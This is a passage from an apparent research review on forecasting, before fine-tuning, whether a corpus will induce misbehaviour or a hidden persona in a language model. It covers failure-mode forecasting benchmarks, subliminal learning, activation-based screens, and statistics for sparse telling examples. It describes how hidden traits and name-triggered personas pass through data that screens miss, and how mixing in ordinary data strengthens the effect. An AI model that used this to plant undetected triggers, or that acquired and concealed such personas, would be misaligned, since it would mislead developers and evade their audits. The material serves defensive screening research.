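One of the datasets that all three auditors missed contains short, sensible answers about yellowing houseplants, stripped screws and chewing puppies, with little to suggest a past era. After training on it, the model gave at least partly historical answers to six of the 81 test questions. One answer placed the model in the 1950s. Another gave the year as about 1892 and dated the Great Fire of London, which happened in 1666, to that time. These answers look more like a small model getting the date wrong than like a coherent Victorian character.

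None of the screens for dates, vocabulary or implied authors should flag this dataset. One answer recommends a high-yield savings account and another mentions packing cubes, so a careful reader would conclude that the author is a present-day assistant. That conclusion fits the text, but it would be a wrong prediction about the model trained on it. The bird names are the opposite case, because their age is easy to recognise but training on them changed small models very little.

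### Forecasting 16 kinds of misbehaviour

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each answered with a probability. Each question concerns one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ten datasets each display one failure mode in one field, such as invented statistics in medical answers. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real training corpora, and ten of these have examples of misbehaviour mixed in.

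To find out what really happened, Chen and colleagues trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, 20 times each. One of the four options in each question is misaligned. Let Δ be the increase, after training, in how often the model chooses it. The failure mode has emerged if the increase is statistically significant across the questions and

Δ > μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same increase when the model is trained on the six harmless datasets. They set K for each model so that harmless training would cross the threshold at most 5% of the time. A rule like this guards against the problem with shutdown answers, where training on almost any of the datasets had the same effect.

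The test covered the five most capable models and nine datasets that were not used to build the forecasters. This produced 426 questions, and the failure mode emerged in 22% of them.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model being trained, predicting itself | 0.45 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model trained on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| Three frontier models shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
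| GPT-5.6 Sol given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

The prompted models saw 100 training examples, a description of the model and the rule for emergence. Showing two models 200 or 350 examples did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time on a version of the test where half the answers were yes. Both did much worse than Sol did on the side-effects collection, but Sol's task there was to choose the likeliest of eight effects, not to judge whether an effect would be large enough to pass a threshold in a particular model.

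### Four signals and a regression

The best forecaster in the table separates reading the data from estimating the probability. It uses four signals, all available before training:

- α is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier training runs on other datasets.
- γ is a score for how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure mode.
- B is the highest γ that the dataset receives for any of the 16 failure modes. It measures how strongly the data encourages misbehaviour in general.
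- b is how often the model chooses the misaligned option before training.

Only γ and B require reading the corpus. GPT-5 uses tools to search and sample the dataset, usually looking at 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a report of at most 200 words on any problematic patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and a few examples and scores the dataset from 0 to 100 for each failure mode. The forecaster averages five such readings.

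Logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. It adds them up with weights learned from 2,336 earlier outcomes, then converts the total z to a number between 0 and 1:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

P(failure mode emerges) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each signal's value is the number of standard deviations it falls above or below its average in the earlier runs. If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, the probability rises to 48%.

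B and γ have a correlation of 0.97 because B is the largest of the γ scores, so the regression splits their joint effect oddly and gives γ a negative weight. That weight doesn't mean that a more coherent push makes the failure less likely. Removing γ and refitting barely changes the AUROC.

Reading the data helps less than the headline figure suggests. On its own, α reaches an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any of the prompted models, simply because some failure modes emerge more often than others. A regression on α and b, which doesn't use the dataset, reaches 0.736, compared with 0.797 for all four signals fitted the same way.

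But α can't help a developer find which datasets cause a particular failure mode, because it is the same for every dataset and so has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its own. For a single failure mode, the version without the reading scores reaches 0.70 on average and the full version 0.79, so reading the corpus raises AUROC by about 0.09 on the question that matters for screening.

The regression also gives better probabilities. When given the four signals, Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did, but its Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always answering 22% would have scored about 0.17. A developer using a model's forecasts should therefore calibrate them against past outcomes before setting a threshold.

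The AUROC of 0.801 is less certain than one might expect from 426 questions, because the questions involve only nine datasets. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### What carries over to identities and eras

None of the 16 failure modes concerns the model's apparent identity or era. A model that claims there are 38 US states might count as hallucinating, and one that claims to have been born in Austria might count as deceptive, but Chen and colleagues did not write their questions to detect such claims.

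The reading stage is a search for suspicious patterns, like the summaries in Egler and colleagues' audits, so GPT-5 could well label the Hitler biography benign. The prompt does mention distinctive personas, but its examples are overconfident, flippant or norm-breaking ones. If GPT-5 did label the biography benign, and γ and B were then one standard deviation below average with the other signals average, the forecast for any failure mode would be about 2%.

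A better prompt would ask how consistently the examples point to one person or period. A forecaster could score many candidates and take the highest score, as B does with failure modes. The forecaster would then need to compare that maximum with the maximum for ordinary corpora, as in the candidate search.

The missing base rate, α, is a bigger obstacle, because without it the forecaster's AUROC falls to 0.655. To estimate α for identities, researchers would have to train models on many corpora that imply different people and record how often the models adopt those identities. The side-effects collection could provide such outcomes for the 19th-century persona, but nobody appears to have run this forecaster on that collection.

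Both studies use small datasets. This is a limitation for commercial fine-tuning, where a corpus can be far larger and come from many sources, but not a serious one for the biography and bird-name datasets, which are also small. All the datasets in the side-effects collection are synthetic, and its test questions are single messages.

Multiple-choice questions may measure a persona poorly. A model might choose "I am an AI assistant" from four options but still describe a Victorian childhood when a user asks about its family. Chen and colleagues treat their questions as a proxy for behaviour in conversation, but a related experiment suggests caution. They used the forecasts to help remove examples from UltraChat, a real training corpus. All four models they tested showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions when trained on the filtered corpus than when trained on the full one.

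The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. GPT-5.5 held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on the full corpus and 2.91 after training on the filtered one. The difference of 0.04 between the last two is too small to distinguish from zero. UltraChat contains little misbehaviour, so an improvement would have been hard to show.

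### Describing a corpus and predicting its effect

An experiment with a more exact way of describing data found the same gap as the houseplant answers and the bird names, which could be unusual cases. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a model instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats.

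Their method, SALVE, looks for the instruction that best explains the data. For prompts xᵢ and responses yᵢ, it searches for the instruction s that minimises

L(s) = −(1/n) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

This is closely related to the likelihood ratio for an implied author. Subtracting L(s) from its value without an instruction gives the average log-likelihood ratio between a model that follows s and one that doesn't. The search has three steps:

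1. SALVE replaces the instruction with 128 adjustable lists of numbers and tunes them until the responses become as probable as possible.
2. It asks the same model to repeat its instruction in words.
3. It builds the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that make a sample of the responses most probable.

The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4 mini never did so in 20 runs, although it saw examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts. One of its suggestions described the writer as a strict solver of number puzzles, which fits the visible text but did not make the responses any more probable.

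SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that did not pass them on in ordinary training. Hu and colleagues suspected that the effect was limited because ordinary training adjusts only some parts of the network. When they trained a different part, or added extra tokens to the instruction during training, models that had shown no sign of the trait began to show it. Whether a text is harmless can therefore depend on how the model is trained.

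Nobody appears to have tried SALVE on the biography or the bird names. It might work well on the biography, because an instruction to answer as Hitler should make all 90 answers more probable. But Hu and colleagues mostly tested SALVE on data that a model had generated under a hidden instruction, so an instruction that fit the data was certain to exist. They also recovered instructions about sycophancy and misalignment from selected examples of real data, which is closer to a corpus that people have written. The method needs access to a model's weights, so only the developers of a proprietary model can use it on that model.

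Chen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in outcomes a reader could explain at best. In their training runs, the failure mode accounted for 8% of the variation, the dataset for another 33%, and differences in how prone models were to each failure mode for 19%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. Even a perfect reader would miss much of this remainder without knowing anything about the model.

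A developer can get some of the missing information from a trial run on a weaker model. In the benchmark, three frontier models had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.64, which rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when they were given the results of training weaker models on the same data. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model's results.

Trial runs can also show how far a trait will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares how often models show a persona on the subject of their training and on other subjects. After a standard transformation, the two rates fall close to a straight line across models. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth for an unsafe persona, and 94% for a sycophantic one. The method requires measuring how often the persona appears on the training subject, which is easy when each answer is visibly unsafe. It is much less clear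 what to count after training on the biography, because a single answer about favourite music shows no persona.

A trial run that reveals no problem is weak evidence of safety. A developer who first tried the bird names on a small model could easily have approved them for GPT-4.1. Developers can also examine the internal activations of the model they intend to train, as Li and colleagues did when they predicted harmful answers from distances measured before training.

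## Can a model's internal activations reveal what the text does not?

A developer who has a model's weights can record its activations as it processes a corpus. These might provide some of the information that forecasters lack when they work from the text alone. Researchers have tried this on hidden preferences for animals, places and politicians, and on traits such as sycophancy. Nobody appears to have published a test on a corpus that implies a particular era or person.

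### Directions and averages

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer updates that list using information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. The activations at the last token of an example can carry information about the whole example, so they serve as a rough summary of it.

A direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Researchers often find one by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another. For example, they might subtract the average for neutral answers from the average for cheerful ones. Multiplying an example's activations by this direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives the example's projection, which should be higher for cheerful text. Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model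 writes, which is called steering and tends to make the answers more cheerful.

The average of a model's activations over a corpus is a dataset-level statistic. Like an average of per-example scores, it can reveal a slight but consistent shift, such as one towards the 19th century in most of the bird names. But the examples also share a subject and format, so a developer needs a reference corpus to distinguish the effects of these from signs of an era.

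### Adding a corpus's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the average to simulate training. For each layer l, they average the activations hₗ at the last token of every training example:

h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σ hₗ(xᵢ)

They then ask the original model test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add a scaled copy of this average to its activations aₗ at every layer:

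ãₗ = aₗ + α·h̄ₗ

The prediction is the share of the resulting answers that show the behaviour, here naming the panda. No weights change at any point.

The main test used four datasets, each generated by a model instructed to love pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The panda dataset contains lists of numbers, and the others contain short answers to ordinary requests. People and language models had removed any example visibly connected to the hidden preference. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

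| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training | After training on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | little change |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | little change |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | little change |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | 0.8% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of the change for three of the four preferences, but was much less reliable about the size. It predicted almost the same rise for pandas and Reagan, about 12 percentage points each, but the actual rise for Reagan was more than five times as large as for pandas.

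The method failed completely for New York. Training on normal data also removed the model's preference for New York, so the fall probably had little to do with the hidden preference. The method also could not have predicted a fall. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and kept the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the model still wrote coherently. That range includes α = 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so the highest rate can't be lower than the original rate.

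Choosing α for the best result also makes the successes less convincing. For Reagan, the prediction was about 20% at α = 2 but between 0% and 12% at α = 3, where the model often produced nonsense. A developer screening a new corpus needs a way to choose α without already knowing the answer. The researchers also recorded a prediction as zero if it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which they set separately for each model and task. The method correctly predicted no large rise on any of the four normal datasets, but a test this small, with an adjustable threshold, can't establish a false positive rate.

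More data did not make the predictions more accurate. At α = 2, the predicted share for Reagan was 17.6% from four examples, 21.4% from 32 and 17.6% from 256. Four examples were probably enough because every example came from a model with a strong bias toward Reagan. The researchers did not test mixtures with ordinary data.

Two other screens, one using keywords and one using GPT-4o, detected nothing in any of the datasets. The researchers told GPT-4o about hidden signals in training data, but they had it score only one response at a time. A newer model reading the whole corpus might do better.

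The results on safety are weaker. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 200 adversarial prompts, and before training it gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time. They predicted higher rates after training on two sets of harmless instructions (47% and 52%) than on secure and insecure code (both about 45%). The actual order was the opposite, with 42% and 45% for the instructions and 48% and 45% for the code. For one of the instruction sets, subtracting twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 48%, as much as adding it did, so the rise in that case may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data.

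The method does save computing time. These are the times on a single A100 graphics processor:

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning (seconds) | Averaging method (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pandas | 2,519 | 449 | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 1,708 | 459 | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it, pandas | 7,371 | 708 | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12b-it, New York | 5,643 | 657 | 12% |

But even the slowest training run took only about two hours, so for corpora of this size a developer could train the model and test it directly. That test would also have shown the fall for New York.

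With this method, a developer looking for an implied identity doesn't need to guess the person first. They could add the average activation from the Hitler biography to a model's activations, then ask the model for its name, birthplace and year of birth.

### When the average contains no signal

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found no trace of hidden preferences in the average activations for number lists, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a direction for each of 55 animals by taking the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that animal and subtracting the average over all the animals. They then steered a model with one of these directions while it wrote lists of numbers.

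Next, they averaged the original model's activations over 512 of these lists and subtracted the average for 512 ordinary lists. The difference did not correlate with the animal's direction, and steering with it did not change the model's favourite animal. This conflicts with the successful prediction for pandas, but the two experiments used different models, and Wang and colleagues did not subtract an average for ordinary data.

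Average gradients worked better than average activations. A gradient shows how the activations would have to change to make the training response more probable, so it depends on how the response differs from what the model would have written. The average gradient correlated with the right animal's direction in Gemma, and more weakly in Llama. When Hadley and Gultepe generated the lists by prompting a model to love an animal instead of steering it, neither gradients nor activations revealed the animal. Yet SALVE usually named the animal from similar data, so a simple average can miss information that a method that uses more compute finds.

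Number lists are a harder test than the biography or the bird names because their meaning is unrelated to the animal. Activations represent meaning, so they are more likely to show that a text is about Austria or that a bird's name is old.

### Projection difference

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced a more targeted statistic in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as evil or sycophancy. Their statistic, the projection difference, measures how much further the training responses lie along that direction than the responses the model would have given anyway. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for one example. Averaging it over a corpus gives

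ΔP(D) = (1/n) Σ v · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)]

where v is the persona vector, a is the model's activations, yᵢ is the training response to prompt xᵢ, and yᵢ′ is the model's own response to the same prompt.

Subtracting the model's own responses matters because training has little effect where those responses already resemble the training data. The table shows invented projections onto a direction for the 19th century.

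| Corpus | Training responses | Model's own responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Modern answers about Victorian ornithology | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Modern answers about birds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, a screen would flag the modern answers about Victorian ornithology almost as strongly as the outdated names.

Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference approximates influence functions, a slower method that uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. The approximation ignores how the network's weights connect one example to another. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, excluding some preparatory calculations for influence functions. Leaving out the model's own responses cut the projection difference time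 to 57 seconds. At 142 seconds per thousand, 10,000 examples would take about 24 minutes.

They tested these scores on individual examples in four datasets, each half harmless and half containing bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or maths mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how evil its answers were. Projection scores worked well for medical advice and opinions, where the training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable for the maths mistakes, and the version that didn't use the model's own responses sometimes failed completely.

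That is discouraging for the bird names, because a question about birds is very different from one about the number of US states. But the experiment tried to use scores to pick out individual examples, which is harder than using average scores to tell whole datasets apart.

The faster version did best on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that looked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. Subtracting the model's own responses is therefore not always worth the extra time.

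### A direction for an era or a person

Projection difference could be adapted to an era as follows:

1. Ask the model a few hundred everyday questions twice, first with an instruction to answer as somebody living in 1850 and then as a present-day assistant.
2. Average the activations over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the direction v.
3. Steer the model with v and check that it now answers as though it lived in the 1800s.
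4. Check that v gives letters from the 1850s a higher projection than modern histories of the 1850s.
5. Calculate the projection difference for the suspect corpus and for ordinary corpora on the same subjects.

The third step matters because some directions have no effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 16 animals, training on number lists tended to pass on a preference more strongly when its direction steered the model more strongly (a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B). Four directions had no effect on the model's answers, and training did not pass on those preferences.

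A named person is harder to isolate, because the difference in activations between "answer as Isaac Newton" and "answer as an assistant" would mostly capture being a 17th-century Englishman. Subtracting the average over many people of the same period and occupation would help isolate Newton, much as Hadley and Gultepe subtracted the average over all animals.

Testing many people would take little more computation than testing one. Because projection is linear, a developer can average the differences in activations once and project that average onto each person's direction. But as in the candidate search, the developer would need to compare the highest score with the highest scores for ordinary corpora. Among 10,000 unrelated people whose scores follow a bell curve, the highest score would typically be nearly four standard deviations above the mean.

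There is some evidence that single directions represent people poorly. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering towards public figures scored 51.4 on average, while prompting Llama 3.1 8B to imitate them scored 89.1. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. The study suggests that steering can strengthen a general disposition but is less effective at supplying knowledge or a complex identity. Detecting a person may be easier than imitating one, since the direction only has to respond to clues already in the text.

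Averaging can also miss a person whom the facts identify only in combination. The model reads each answer in the biography separately, so its activations for an answer about favourite music reflect that answer alone. Unless individual answers shift the activations slightly towards Hitler, averaging over all 90 will not reveal him. A developer could instead put ten answers in one prompt and record the activations after the last. These should reflect the combined evidence, since a few of these facts in a prompt were enough to change Llama's persona. Grouping would probably help less with the bird names, which had almost no effect in a prompt.

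The side-effects collection would be convenient for testing an era direction because it contains hundreds of datasets that produce a 19th-century persona. Ye and colleagues list interpretability methods as a possible way to predict side effects.

### Comparing corpora feature by feature

A persona vector can only detect a trait that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, like the one Yan and colleagues applied to Diplomacy games, avoid this limit by providing a large set of directions, called features, in advance. They learn to rebuild each of the model's activations from a few of these features, and researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

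Some of a model's internal features correspond to personas. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. One feature represented a "toxic persona", and steering the original model with it produced misaligned answers. They found this feature by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, so their procedure can't screen a corpus before training.

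*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a simple way to compare two datasets. For each feature f, it calculates

d(f) = share of documents in the first dataset that activate f − share in the second

and lists the features with the largest differences. On film descriptions of different genres and answers in different tones, the top features matched the known differences. When comparing the outputs of different models, the method found larger differences than two language-model baselines did, at lower cost. For the bird names, a reference corpus of modern answers about birds would cancel the features for birds and short answers. A feature for old-fashioned names, if the autoencoder has one, should then be near the top of the list.

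The most thorough check of whether such differences predict the effects of training is by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They studied Dolci, a dataset in which each prompt has a preferred response and a rejected one. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to write like the preferred responses. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to occur together, because an autoencoder often splits one concept into several narrow features.
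2. Group the response pairs by topic, using the features in both responses.
3. Within each topic, measure how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep the differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how often each group of features appeared in its answers before and after. The predicted differences explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. A second procedure, which looked for effects on particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. The first procedure also showed that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training.

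The 90% figure comes from prompts in Dolci itself, so it shows only that the model learned the features of the preferred responses on the same kinds of prompt. Training on the bird names is worrying because it changes answers to unrelated questions, and this comparison did not measure that effect.

Fine-tuning corpora usually have only one response per prompt, with no second response to compare it to. A developer could use the model's own response as the rejected response, as projection difference does. Bhalla and colleagues also adapted their method to data without pairs, and used it to find a large group of questionable fan fiction in training data from an earlier stage.

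The features found depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that changing only the random starting point produced different sets of features. Many features in one autoencoder had no close match in another but were still easy to interpret. One autoencoder might therefore have a clear feature for Victorian speech while another has none, so finding no such feature is weak evidence that a corpus is modern.

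### Whose activations to use

Like SALVE, all of these methods need access to a model's weights. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 could run the screen on an open model instead, but the result might not apply to GPT-4.1.

Blank and colleagues tested how well trait directions carry over between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They gave each model text that the other had written when instructed to have a trait, then steered the reading model with its own direction for that trait. Steering made text easier to predict much more reliably when the model was reading its own text than when it was reading the other's. Steering OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder for it to predict.

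Directions carry over better between versions of one model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after it has become an assistant. A developer who updates a model could therefore reuse its era direction, after checking that the direction still works.

An open model that doesn't adopt the persona, such as Qwen3-8B, might still be useful for analyzing the corpus because its activations might distinguish old bird names from modern ones. This would not show whether GPT-4.1 would adopt the persona.

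## What happens when the telling examples are a small part of the data?

The biography and the bird-name corpus are unusual in that almost every example is telling, meaning that it carries evidence of the implied person or period. Companies often fine-tune on a mixture of sources, in which telling examples might make up 1% of the data or less. An average over the whole corpus could easily miss them. But they can still change the model, and in some experiments adding ordinary data made the change much larger.

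### How mixing weakens an average

Take the earlier score for how old-fashioned an example looks. Ordinary examples have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and telling examples have an average of δ. If a share ε of the n examples are telling, the average over the corpus is about εδ. Chance alone moves the average of n independent scores by about 1/√n, so the signal in standard deviations is

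z = εδ√n

With 10,000 examples, 1% of them telling, and δ = 1, z is 1. About one ordinary corpus in six would score at least that high, so this result can't be distinguished from noise. If the developer could average only the 100 telling examples, z would be δ√100 = 10, which almost never happens by chance.

Collecting more of the same mixture raises z slowly. If telling examples make up 1% of the data, it would take a million examples to reach a z of 10. Adding only ordinary data lowers z, and quadrupling the corpus this way halves it. Donoho and Jin (2004) point out in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* that a small group of unusual values doesn't noticeably affect a sum over all n values if the group is much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 examples.

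### Grouping the examples first

A developer who doesn't know which examples are telling can divide the corpus into groups and average each one. There are several ways to do this:

- By source, using the file or dataset that each example came from.
- By speaker, using the name, account or opening instruction in the prompt.
- By format, such as prompts that share a template or contain code.
- By topic, using a clustering algorithm to put prompts with similar meanings together.

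Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, use a more flexible method. A language model describes each prompt in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and a clustering algorithm sorts the phrases into 25,000 groups, so one prompt can belong to several groups. When they clustered whole prompts instead, they had trouble separating a prompt's topic from its wording. They built the method to trace a trained model's failures back to its data, but a developer could use the same groups before training.

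The groups can include examples that aren't telling. If k of a group's g examples are telling, its signal is z = kδ/√g. The table gives some possible results for 100 telling examples in a corpus of 10,000, with δ = 1.

| Group | Examples | Telling examples | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Broad topic | 1,000 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Narrow topic | 200 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Exactly the telling examples | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

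The narrow topic gives a clearer signal than the broad one although it misses 40 of the telling examples.

The grouping must not depend on the scores. If a developer takes the 100 highest-scoring examples from an ordinary corpus of 10,000, their average score is about 2.7 and z is about 27. Clustering the responses can cause a milder form of this problem because it tends to put old-fashioned answers together, so grouping by prompt is safer.

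### The cost of searching many groups

A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag about 25 of 500 ordinary groups by chance. The Bonferroni correction, also used for the 14 descriptions of a corpus, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each group's threshold becomes 0.01%, which raises the required z from 1.6 to about 3.7. With 25,000 groups, the required z would be 4.6. Isolating the telling examples can raise z from 1 to 10, which more than makes up for the stricter threshold.

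But the correction sets a minimum size for what the screen can find. To have a 90% chance of passing the 3.7 threshold, a group needs an expected z of about 5. That takes 25 telling examples if δ is 1, 100 if δ is 0.5, and about 1,100 if δ is 0.15, the value in the first illustration of averaging. At a δ of 0.15, the 208 bird names would reach a z of only 2.2 even if the developer isolated them perfectly.

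These figures assume that examples are independent, which is especially doubtful for examples that share a source or speaker. If each pair of scores in a group has a correlation of 0.05, the signal from 100 telling examples falls from 10 to 4.1. False alarms are a bigger problem, because about 32 of 500 ordinary groups of 100 examples would pass the corrected threshold, which is meant to limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.

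Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, demonstrates the same error in comparisons of word frequencies. He compared 1,844 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from two decades, using a standard test that treats every word as an independent draw. By this test, about 40% of the 193,170 different words were significantly more common in one decade. He then assigned the transcripts to two sets at random, so any difference between the sets was due to chance. In most of 100 such trials, the test still flagged many more words than it should have.

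His solution is to build the null distribution by shuffling whole documents. A developer could treat each conversation, or each question with all its paraphrases, as one unit and randomly reassign the units to the group or to the rest of the corpus. The statistic would be the difference in average score between the group and the rest. With 500 groups, the developer needs at least 9,999 shuffles, since fewer can't produce a p-value as low as 0.01%. Mildenberger recommends millions of shuffles when testing many words.

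### Counting extreme examples

Some telling examples stand out individually, and a developer can detect these without finding the right groups. Donoho and Jin develop an idea that the statistician John Tukey introduced with a story. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's statistic, higher criticism, compares the two numbers:

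HC = √n · (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √[α(1 − α)]

Donoho and Jin calculate this for many values of α and take the largest result. They prove that, in very large samples, the resulting test works whenever the best possible test would, even when the number and size of the unusual values are unknown.

If the 100 telling examples have a δ of 2, the average over all 10,000 examples gives a z of only 2. But about 29 examples score above 3, compared with 13.5 in an ordinary corpus, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. If δ is 1, no cut-off does better than the average. Counting high-scoring examples could therefore work for a few archaic bird names, but not for facts about Hitler that are each true of many people.

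Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, apply the method to words. One intended use is deciding whether two texts have different authors when nobody knows which words distinguish them. They test whether each word's occurrences are split between the texts as chance would predict, then combine the p-values. This wouldn't help if each outdated name occurs once in the suspect corpus and never in an equally large reference corpus, because a single occurrence has to fall in one of the two, so its p-value is 1. If the reference corpus is 100 times as large, the p-value is about 0.01, and a few hundred such names together are strong evidence that the vocabularies differ. The developer would still have to check that the difference is one of age.

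### How ordinary data can strengthen the effect

Dilution, which hides the telling examples, strengthened their effect on the model in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the bird names. Fine-tuned on only the 600 outdated names, addressed from Michael, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to 8.1% of general questions that began with his name. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, addressed from James or Alice, the share rose to 71.9%, and in Gemma-3-4b-it it reached 77.3%. For questions from James or Alice, the share stayed at about 6% or less. Clarke and colleagues call this effect homeopathic learning.

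The extra training time doesn't explain the rise. In a control experiment on Gemma with the same number of examples and training steps, but only 100 outdated names, the share was 7.7%. But the measurement exaggerates the effect, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A human rater checked 220 answers that it had labelled 19th-century and found a coherent persona in 55.5%. Most of the others contained only archaic or historical fragments.

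With the corpus fixed at 5,000 examples, Qwen3-8B showed the persona most when 2% to 15% of the names were outdated. When 60% or more were outdated, it showed the persona less than 5% of the time on average. So a corpus-wide average would give only a weak signal for the mixtures that affected this model most.

The type of ordinary data matters a lot. The table shows the share of 19th-century answers to Michael when 200 of the 5,000 examples had outdated names.

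| The other 4,800 examples | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Audubon's names still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |

The effect almost disappeared in separate runs that used general instructions in place of bird names. Unrelated data also weakened the effect when the researchers mixed it with related data. In a subliminal-learning experiment, a model learned to answer Michael in German. It was trained on lists of numbers that a German-speaking model had written for him, mixed with ordinary lists. Replacing half of the ordinary lists with general instructions lowered the share of German answers from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the responses. Replacing all of the ordinary lists lowered the share to zero.

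### Why the contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a simple regression. In each telling example, either the task (naming a bird) or the trigger (the name Michael) could account for the unusual response. If the two always occur together, the data can't show which one is responsible. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking the unusual response to the task takes only a small change because the model represents the task much more strongly than a name. The persona then doesn't appear in answers to questions about politics, which don't involve naming a bird. Examples that pair the name James with a current bird name rule out the task as the explanation, so the model learns to associate the old bird names with Michael. Since the name Michael can appear in any question, the persona can then appear in answers on other topics.

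For nₚ telling examples and n_c ordinary ones, the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here q measures how closely the ordinary examples resemble the telling ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers' illustration has a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 telling examples, which gives these values:

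| Ordinary examples | Unrelated (q = 0) | Loosely related (q = 0.1) | Same task (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

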